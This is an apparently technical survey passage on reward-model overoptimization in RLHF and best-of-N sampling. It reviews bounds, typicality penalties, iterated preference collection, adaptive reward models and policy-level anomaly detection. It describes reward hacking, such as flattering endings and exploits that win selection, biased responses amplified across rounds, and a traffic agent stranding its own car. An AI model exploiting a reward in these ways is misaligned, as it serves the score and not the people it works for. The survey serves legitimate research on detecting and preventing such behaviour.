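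With N = 512, picking the best sample makes a response at the very top 512 times as probable, one at the 99th percentile about three times as probable, and one at the 95th percentile almost impossible. Half of all selected responses come from the top 0.14% of the policy's responses.

The KL divergence between the selected distribution and the policy therefore has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

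The right-hand side is 1.40 nats for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and about 5.24 for N = 512. Doubling N adds at most about 0.7 nats, so the divergence grows slowly even when N is large.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

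Beirami and colleagues also show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For N = 512, this error is negligible if every response has a probability far below two in a million. Long answers usually meet this condition, but answers to a yes-or-no question do not.

The distribution of selected responses can be unusual even when no single response is. Suppose one response in 512 ends by flattering the user, and the reward model ranks such responses above all others. A reference set of 5,000 responses from the policy would contain about ten of them, so a detector might well not flag them. At N = 512, 63% of the selected responses would end with flattery, more than 300 times the share in the reference set. A developer could detect this shift by comparing a batch of selected responses with the reference set, but not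 by testing each response separately.

The ratio between the two distributions doesn't help find bad winners either, because it depends only on $u$, the rank that the reward model gives the response. An honest answer and an exploit with the same rank therefore have the same ratio. The log-ratio of an optimally trained policy has the same limitation.

One round of selection can multiply a response's probability by at most N, because a response can win only if it appears among the N draws. But developers sometimes fine-tune a model on its own selected responses, as Beirami and colleagues note was done with Llama 2. If the new model reproduced the selected distribution exactly, a second round could raise a response's probability to as much as $N^2$ times its original value.

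### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues tried to make best-of-N safer by penalising atypical candidates. Their method, caution, adapts random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to help reinforcement learning agents find new situations. In RND, a predictor network learns to reproduce the outputs of a target network with fixed random weights on the situations the agent has visited. The predictor's error tends to be small in familiar situations and large in new ones, so the agent receives a bonus for a large error.

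Caution turns the bonus into a penalty and replaces the random target with part of the reward model. It works in four steps.

1. Take the internal representation $T(x,y)$ from an early layer of the frozen reward model. The main experiments use the tenth layer.
2. Have the policy answer a set of training questions, and train a smaller network $P_\theta(x,y)$ to predict $T(x,y)$ on those answers. This step needs no human labels or correct answers.
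3. For each of the N candidates, compute the prediction error $\alpha(x,y) = \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of $R(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$.

Yu and colleagues rescale the rewards and the errors to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that both are on the same scale when $\lambda$ is applied. In their test of different strengths, $\lambda = 1$ means that only the error counts, so $\lambda$ there appears to be a mixing weight, with the reward multiplied by $1 - \lambda$. Suppose candidate A has a reward of 2.0 and an error of 2.5, while B has a reward of 1.2 and an error of −0.5. A scores higher at $\lambda = 0.2$, by 1.10 to 1.06, but B scores higher at $\lambda = 0.8$, by 0.64 to −1.6.

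Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward. An ensemble of reward models can also supply a penalty, but caution needs only one reward model.

### Results on three tests with answer keys

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the policy's answers to at most 5,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested it on other GSM8K questions, on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best N between 1 and 512, then at N = 512.

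| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Accuracy with the penalty still falls by 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes the improvement as monotonic. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model almost always selects a wrong answer at N = 512, and the penalty only partly corrects this.

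To see whether the choice of target matters, Yu and colleagues compared caution with ordinary RND on GSM8K.

| $\lambda$ | Caution, peak | Caution, N = 512 | RND, peak | RND, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 78.9% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 (error only) | 81.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

The random target never raises the peak, but at $\lambda = 0.8$ it recovers 3.7 of the points that selection by reward alone loses at N = 512. Random features therefore carry some information about bad winners, but the reward model's features carry much more. One likely reason is that they already separate the kinds of text that matter for the reward model's scores.

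A more accurate predictor can be a worse detector. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had about half the error of the simplified ones on training-type responses, but gave lower peak accuracy (about 80% against 82%). Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

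The best strength, 0.8, comes from a comparison on GSM8K itself, so the optimizer's curse may slightly inflate the GSM8K results. Strengths from 0.6 to 0.8, and even 1, all work, which suggests that the bias is minor.

### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. It has four main assumptions.

1. Each response is a vector of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.
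2. The true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and it depends only on the part of the vector that lies in a small subspace $V$.
3. The learned reward is also a weighted sum. It is exactly right inside $V$ and may be arbitrarily wrong about the part outside.
4. The target network is random, and the predictor trains only on points in $V$, until it matches the target there.

In an example with two-entry vectors, $V$ is the set of points whose second entry is zero. A linear predictor learns the target's weight for the first entry. Its weight for the second entry keeps its random starting value, because that entry is zero in all the training data. The prediction error is zero for (3, 0) and grows with the size of the second entry. The learned reward goes wrong outside $V$, and the error measures how far outside a response lies.

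Under these assumptions, caution's shortfall from a perfect selector becomes negligible, as a share of the perfect selector's true reward, as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N achieves only a fixed fraction of the perfect selector's reward,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's error divided by that of the true reward. If the two are equal, the fraction is 71%, which matches the 1.77 out of 2.51 in the earlier example with 100 candidates.

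The theorem thus describes a different loss from the one in the experiments. In the theorem, ordinary best-of-N keeps improving with N, but more slowly than it could, whereas on GSM8K its accuracy falls.

The fourth assumption also differs from the practical method in two ways. First, the proof covers a random target, which worked poorly in the experiments, but not the reward model's features, which worked well. Second, the theorem's predictor is trained only on responses that the reward model judges correctly, while the candidates also vary outside that region. In the experiments, the training data and the candidates both come from the policy, with no filtering to remove responses that the reward model misjudges.

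The proof also assumes that the parts of a response inside and outside $V$ are independent, which means that unusual features carry no information about quality and novelty is never a sign of improvement.

### Typical answers and correct answers

On two of the three test sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical candidate, the one with the smallest prediction error, worked better than combining typicality with reward. On GSM8K, adding the reward raised accuracy by only 1.3 points at the peak and 0.8 at N = 512. Most of the benefit over ordinary best-of-N at N = 512 therefore comes from choosing typical answers, and little from correcting the reward model's scores.

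Yu and colleagues attribute the result on BigBench-Hard to a reward model that fails on problems much harder than its training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why typical answers are more often correct. Part of the reason is format. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a row of hash signs, and Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out answers in the wrong format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct answer with the right ending from 976th to first.

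Picking the best of many samples helps a system that has to produce answers in a fixed format, but a simple rule that rejects badly formatted answers might achieve much of the same gain. Grading the content of every answer regardless of format would show how much of the gain comes from better content.

Another possible reason is that correct solutions to a maths problem tend to agree, while wrong ones differ from one another. The typical answer is then often correct, which is also why a majority vote over many answers often works. The paper compares caution with three other sampling rules but not with a majority vote, which needs neither a reward model nor a predictor.

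Outside mathematics, a more typical answer may not be more likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives an outdated dose in 70% of its answers to a medical question and the current dose in 30%. Choosing the most typical answer favours the outdated dose. For a poem or a research idea, the most typical response may be competent but dull. Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested it only on tasks with answer keys.

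Yu and colleagues use the policy's own samples as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but these samples are also a weaker reference than they first appear. As with SFT samples, the method doesn't require checking the reward model on them first. Results on GSM8K are direct evidence against the reward model's reliability on these samples. When it chose among 512 ordinary samples from the policy, its selections were nearly eight points less accurate than at a smaller N.

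On GSM8K, the candidates come from the reference distribution, since the same policy wrote both in answer to the same kind of question. Any detector would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 at telling random candidates from fresh reference samples. Caution's score can still be useful, because it ranks responses by how close they are to the middle of one distribution. But deciding which of two distributions a response came from is a different task, so success at this ranking is limited evidence for novelty detection in general.

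### Limiting the selected distribution

An alternative is to limit how far selection can move the distribution, without giving each response a novelty score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's own responses:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. Selection can make a response at most N times as probable, so the mean squared error among the winners is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 on ordinary samples could have one of 0.1 on the winners at N = 100 and 0.32 at N = 1,000.

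More samples also give the policy more chances to produce a good response. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage number $C$, the average ratio between a good policy's probabilities and the actual policy's, taken over the good policy's responses. If the good policy always gives one particular answer and the actual policy gives it 10% of the time, $C$ is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound how far best-of-N falls short of the good policy by

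$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the loss is 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. It falls and then rises, which matches the rise and then fall in performance in the experiments. They also construct cases where the loss does grow with N in this way, so the second term is not just an artefact of the proof.

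Even with the best N, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a better method can reach a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times larger than $\varepsilon$. The problem is that N controls both how many good responses the system can find and how strongly it favours high scores.

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims to sample from

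$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{R(x,y) - r_0}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and the cut-off $r_0$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the reward minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from one. The algorithm estimates $r_0$ from N samples, then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one.

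Suppose five equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At $\beta = 0.2$, the cut-off is 3 and the algorithm always returns the response with a reward of 4. At $\beta = 1$, the cut-off is about 1.33, and the top three responses have probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. At $\beta = 4$, all five remain possible, with probabilities from 10% to 30%. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to these probabilities but doesn't push the system further towards the highest score. Conformal Policy Control also keeps a cap on the likelihood ratio separate from the amount of computation.

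Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, MMLU's maths and chemistry exam questions, and MATH. The table shows how much each method raised the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, in per cent. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the new algorithm used up to 8,192 with the best value of $\beta$.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, new | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, new | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, new |
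|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The new algorithm has a higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is with OASST on GSM8K, where it mostly restores accuracy to the level of a single sample. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but fixed N at a value where best-of-N had already begun to fail. They suspect that the differences are small because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a good N is nearly optimal in that case.

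Yu and colleagues, who share a co-author with this work, call the distribution-level method too conservative. It gives two responses with the same reward the same weight relative to the policy, even if one is a plain answer and the other an obvious exploit. Caution can distinguish them if the exploit has unusual features. On GSM8K, accuracy fell less with caution than with the chi-squared method, and combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. The paper shows this comparison only in a chart for one test set.

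In return, the distribution-level method has a guarantee that depends on $\varepsilon$ rather than on what counts as typical. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by having people judge a random sample of the policy's responses, which would then be a validated distribution in the full sense. But a modest sample can miss the errors that selection favors. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by 3 points and is exactly right about the rest. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.09, and the error among best-of-1,000 winners could be as large as 3. A sample of 200 judged responses would have an 82% chance of containing no overrated responses, in which case the developer would conclude that the reward model makes no errors.

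## Earlier checkpoints as the reference

Human judgements of a policy's responses stay relevant under best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, but when the policy is trained, they become less relevant with each later checkpoint. Developers can update the reference by collecting new judgements on the outputs of newer checkpoints. They can also use those outputs without having anyone judge them, which costs less but leaves the reference unvalidated.

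### Why developers refresh preference data

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an early cautionary result from Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). They froze a fully trained reward model, the best from several runs, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The game's own score shows how well the agent actually plays. During training, that score collapsed while the reward model's score rose.

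The new agent probably reached situations that were missing from the reward model's training data. Nobody was giving feedback any more, so the reward model's mistakes went uncorrected. The paper recommends online feedback, in which people keep judging the agent's behaviour during training and correct loopholes as the agent finds them. Because people can't judge everything, the paper also suggests asking for feedback when the reward model is uncertain.

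Language model developers adopted a version of this with separate rounds. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic researchers introduced iterated RLHF in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the preference data. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in Meta's Llama 2, whose developers repeatedly collected preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on them, and adds that collecting new pairs takes a lot of time and money.

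### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied how overoptimization changes when developers repeat the pipeline. Each of their four rounds had four steps.

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model, always starting from the same network, trains on some combination of the new and old pairs.
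4. A policy trains against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the gold one. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

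The table lists the three design choices they varied.

| Choice | Options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds pooled |
| Reward model | Latest only, mean or lowest score of all so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | SFT model, last round's policy, or a blend | SFT model |

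In the first round, the gold score fell steeply and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so this distance is at least 0.78 nats per token, meaning the policy typically gave its own tokens more than twice the probability that the SFT model did. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because, at a strength of 0.0001, it deducted only 0.02 points for a distance of 200 nats.

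By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model no longer showed the first round's steep fall in gold score. Their gold scores stayed positive even at high KL, however the researchers combined the preference data, though the sign means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The gap between the trained and gold reward models' scores also narrowed from round to round.

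Pooling all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This is partly because the pooled reward model had 4,000 pairs by round four, while the others had 1,000. But the source of the pairs also matters, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs prevented the collapse too, with no more data than the one in round one. A single round with 4,000 pairs from the SFT model would show how much of pooling's advantage comes from quantity alone.

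Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old data. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly beat using only the latest model. When they had 160 million, taking either the mean or the lowest of their scores worked almost as well by round four as pooling the old and new data.

### What remained after four rounds

Gains flattened after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues looked for overoptimization in the full distribution of scores as well as in the average. They rescaled both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match.

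The discrepancy fell as the policy approached the responses the current reward model had trained on, and rose again as the policy moved past them. This happened in every round, and most rapidly in the first. New data therefore moves the region where the reward model works well, but the policy can still leave that region before the next round begins.

The measure can also miss errors, because it compares the distributions of the two models' scores instead of their scores for each response. If the gold model gives two responses scores of 1 and 0 and the trained model gives them 0 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the models rank the responses in opposite order.

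Further rounds are not guaranteed to converge either. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later receive. In each round, a policy is trained against the reward model, people judge the policy's responses, and the reward model is retrained on those judgements. In that theory, the reward model is stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

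Policy training can violate this condition badly. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the SFT model and have rewards of 1.00 and 1.01. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy produces the second response with odds of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1 to 1. With a strength of 0.0001, the odds are $e^{100}$ to 1. Lowering the second reward by 0.02 would then reverse the odds, and the next round's data would contain only the first response.

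### Continuing from an overoptimized checkpoint

A developer who restarts from the SFT model every round loses the previous round's policy training. Continuing from the last policy keeps that training, but in these experiments the policies that did so overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same sampling rule for preference data but restarted from the SFT model improved every round.

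Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. If an overoptimized policy writes a certain kind of good response once in 100,000 attempts, and each batch has 256 responses, one will appear about every 390 batches. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited it. The corrected model would give these responses high scores, but PPO would rarely have one to reinforce.

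The third option blends the weights of the last round's starting policy and final policy:

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ is the weights at the start of the previous round, $\theta_{k-1}$ is the weights at its end, and $\eta$ controls how much of the training carries over. Setting $\eta$ to 1 is the same as continuing from $\theta_{k-1}$. Blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs with the worst overoptimization did not recover. The researchers suspect that blending might match or outperform restarting if given more rounds.

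Restarting a language policy against a frozen reward model succeeded, whereas a new Atari agent exploited the frozen reward model it was given. The two cases differ in where the new policy starts. Every restarted language policy begins from the same SFT model and may follow a similar path, and the pooled data contain responses from several points along that path. The Atari agent started from scratch, so it was less likely to behave as its predecessor did.

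### How far the simulation generalises

These results are good evidence that judgements on new outputs reduce overoptimization in a controlled setting, and that an overoptimized policy is a poor place to start the next round. They are weaker evidence about how many rounds a full-sized chatbot would need, because the policy is tiny by current standards. However, Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve.

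The gold model also gives the same answer every time, which makes it a more convenient judge than people, who disagree, get tired and may fall for a persuasive but false response. If an exploit fools the people who label new pairs, another round of labels will reinforce it. Part of the measured collapse could also be the gold model's own error, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) suggests that new labels take longer to work. It starts from preference data that favours an unwanted bias and runs five rounds of RLHF. After each round, the best policy so far writes four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranks them, and the new pairs are added to the old ones. Each round restarts from the initial model, the option that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

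The share of biased responses rose rapidly towards 100% in round one, and similarly in rounds two and three. The rise was slower in round four and much smaller in round five, once the bias in the pooled data had decreased. By then, the policies' win rates were also improving less than in earlier rounds. A developer who stopped after three rounds because quality had levelled off would have kept the bias. Pooling may have contributed to the delay in reducing the bias, since biased pairs from earlier rounds stay in the dataset.

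### Small steps and a growing distance

If a developer updates a detector's reference at every new checkpoint to the previous checkpoint's outputs, each checkpoint's outputs can look familiar even if the policy has moved far from the SFT model.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. A feature of the responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by 0.2 with each checkpoint. The detector flags values above the reference's 95th percentile. The table shows the twentieth checkpoint measured against two references.

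| Reference | AUROC | Share flagged | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | 0.56 | 7% | 0.02 nats |
| SFT model | 0.998 | 99% | 8 nats |

Against the previous checkpoint, the detector does little better than guessing, and the flagged share is barely above the 5% expected with no change. The 20 small divergences between consecutive checkpoints add up to only 0.4 nats, while the divergence from the SFT model is 8 nats. For normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means, so 20 equal steps in the same direction produce 400 times the divergence of one step.

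A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference model changes between rounds. In the blended runs of Wolf and colleagues, each round's starting policy became the new reference. Both the blended and the continued policies began later rounds with a much higher KL from the SFT model, because changes from earlier rounds had accumulated.

With a fixed reference, by contrast, further movement hardly changes the flagged share once 99% of responses are above the threshold. In the example, five more checkpoints would raise the share only from 99.1% to 99.96%. A developer can use both the previous checkpoint to detect sudden changes and the SFT model to track total movement.

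A third kind of reference pools the outputs of all earlier checkpoints, so the detector treats any exploit that an earlier policy often used as familiar. This is appropriate if people judged the exploit and the reward model learned to give it a low score. If nobody judged it, the detector stops flagging the exploit while the reward model still overrates it.

### MetaRM and wider score gaps

Several methods adapt the reward model to a changing policy without new human labels. Dou and colleagues developed one, MetaRM, after noticing that a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt moved closer together as PPO training progressed. They took this as a sign that the reward model could no longer distinguish the new responses. MetaRM therefore uses four steps to train the reward model to distinguish them again.

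1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the latest policy and measure how far apart their scores are.
2. Move the reward model's weights temporarily in the direction that widens the gaps.
3. At these temporary weights, compute the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the original human preference pairs.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights.

For $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt, the measure in the first step is

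$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(\lvert R(x,s_i) - R(x,s_j)\rvert\big)$$

The absolute value means $J$ doesn't depend on which response scores higher. With two responses, a gap of 0.1 gives $J = 0.26$ and a gap of 2 gives 0.44, even if the larger gap favours the worse response. Only the original preference pairs indicate which response should score higher. Dou and colleagues interpret the procedure as learning more from the original pairs that also help separate the new responses.

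They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's preference data for dialogue and OpenAI's for summaries. People who didn't know which model had written which response compared each round's policy with the SFT model on 100 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the new policy, in per cent.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
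| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 |

Against ordinary PPO, the best round won 58% and lost 18% on harmlessness, won 67% and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. With 100 prompts, a drop of four points could easily be chance, but the win rate fell in the last round on all three tasks. The authors conclude that the method has an upper limit that varies by task.

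The human comparisons are evidence that the policies improved, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation, because scores can also move closer together when responses become more alike. By the paper's diversity measures, responses after ordinary PPO were much more alike than the SFT model's. If two responses are almost equally good, their scores should be similar, and forcing the scores apart makes the reward model worse.

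On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the reward model's accuracy during MetaRM training stayed close to its accuracy during ordinary training, so adaptation did not damage it on old responses. This test does not measure how often the better of two new responses gets the higher score when MetaRM widens the gap between their scores.

### DIAL and embeddings that hide the difference

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that changes the reward model's internal representation. It trains on labelled preference pairs from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. A small network called the critic learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings. The reward model learns preferences from the source pairs while also learning to make the two kinds of embeddings indistinguishable.

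The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. Wu and Choudhury use it to bound the reward model's error on the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ is the error on the source domain, $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes, and $W_1$ is the distance between the two domains. For example, with a source error of 0.25, $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.2, the target error is at most 0.35. Training the reward model reduces the distance between the embeddings of the two domains, but the formula uses the distance between their distributions of prompts and responses, which training can't change. Two texts can have similar embeddings even if people would judge them differently.

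Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this with an odd-one-out example. The odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the source task and a fruit among vegetables in the target task. The reward model could align fruits in one task with vegetables in the other and learn the rule "not fruit", which is right for the source task but wrong for the target.

Most of their tests concern changes of domain. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when preferences moved from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when they moved from tidy text to noisy internet posts. With only ten labelled safety examples, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. These gains support using DIAL on a new language, but they are weak evidence about how it would handle a policy searching for high scores.

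In one smaller test, the researchers used the policy's current responses as the target domain. The prompts were potentially harmful questions that the policy should either answer or refuse, so the researchers could check each decision. After every pass of PPO, they sampled responses from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. Each prompt has a clearly correct decision, which leaves less room for subtle exploits than open-ended writing does.

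DIAL also creates a problem for novelty detection. It trains the embeddings to make labelled and new text indistinguishable. If training succeeded, a Mahalanobis detector using those embeddings would have an AUROC near 0.5, so it could not pick out the new responses, which nobody had judged.

### R2M and labels from the reward model itself

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives the policy's last-layer hidden states as well as the text of the response. The influence of these states starts at zero and grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as the preferred and rejected ones. A second loss term widens the differences among the scores.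 R2M updates only the scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states, which keeps the added computation low.

The labels therefore come from the reward model's own scores. Suppose four responses score 5.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, and the one at 5.1 is an exploit. The update trains the reward model to score the exploit above the response at 1.0, even if the response at 1.0 is the best of the four.

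Despite this risk, the reported gains are substantial. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The basic algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The fourth column is for a version that updates the scoring layer without using the policy's hidden states.

| Policy | SFT | RLOO | Scoring layer only | R2M |
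|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 22.9% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

R2M raised the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.3% to 81.6%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the LLaMA3 policy reached only 25.4%, below plain RLOO. The hidden states therefore contain useful information, but the reward model has to learn how to use it.

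R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. This is the best evidence that the self-made labels did not simply reinforce existing errors, because the test labels did not come from the reward model. But the responses in those pairs came from the dataset, so the test did not measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, and the policy had moved further from its reference model than under plain RLOO. Huang, Xia and colleagues also cite higher average rewards as evidence for R2M, but rewards rise during overoptimization too.

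Making better use of old labels is another way to avoid collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the reward model learns from the SFT model's responses while the policy's responses move away from them. The paper repeatedly corrects the reward model for this mismatch and reports that the corrected model is more accurate on the current policy's samples. Off-policy corrections generally reweight old examples, as Fannjiang and colleagues do for proteins with likelihood ratios, and likewise depend on overlap between the old and new distributions.

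A developer can test any of these methods by having people judge a few hundred pairs of outputs from the latest policy, then comparing how often the adapted and original reward models agree with those judgments. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The test needs fewer labels than Wolf and colleagues used for training in each round.

### Comparing a whole policy with a trusted one

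A thoroughly checked policy can serve as a fixed reference for others. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this idea into a benchmark called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, whose performance people have verified as acceptable though not the best possible, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. It classifies the policy as a whole instead of flagging single outputs.

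The benchmark grew out of experiments with hand-written reward functions that were slightly wrong. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars instead of their commute time. Small policies merged normally, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let the other cars drive faster but left its passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions.

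They also measured the correlation between the faulty and true rewards at a checkpoint from the first 1% of training and at the one with the highest faulty reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint, so good agreement early in training doesn't guarantee good agreement later. It was still positive in most cases, but reward hacking occurred anyway.

For Polynomaly, they trained policies of different sizes in traffic and COVID-response simulations, and one author labelled each policy by its true reward. The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for the next action with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation. They use two distances between the distributions $P$ and $Q$:

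$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\big)^2$$

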